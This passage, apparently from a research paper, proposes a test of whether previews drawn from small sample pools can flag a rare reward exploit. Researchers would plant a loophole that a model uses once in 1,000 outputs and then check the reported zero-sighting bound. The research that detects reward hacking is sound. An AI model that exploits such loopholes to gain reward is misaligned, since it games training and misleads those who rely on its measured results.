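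Rare exploits need a separate test. Researchers could plant a loophole that the base model uses about once in 1,000 outputs, draw pools of 100, and then train the model. About 90% of the pools would contain no example of the exploit, so previews based on them would predict no exploitation. The test would check whether the zero-sighting bound reported with those previews was high enough to show that the exploit could dominate at the tilt used. The number puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues would suit this test because a program can check whether each solution is legitimate.
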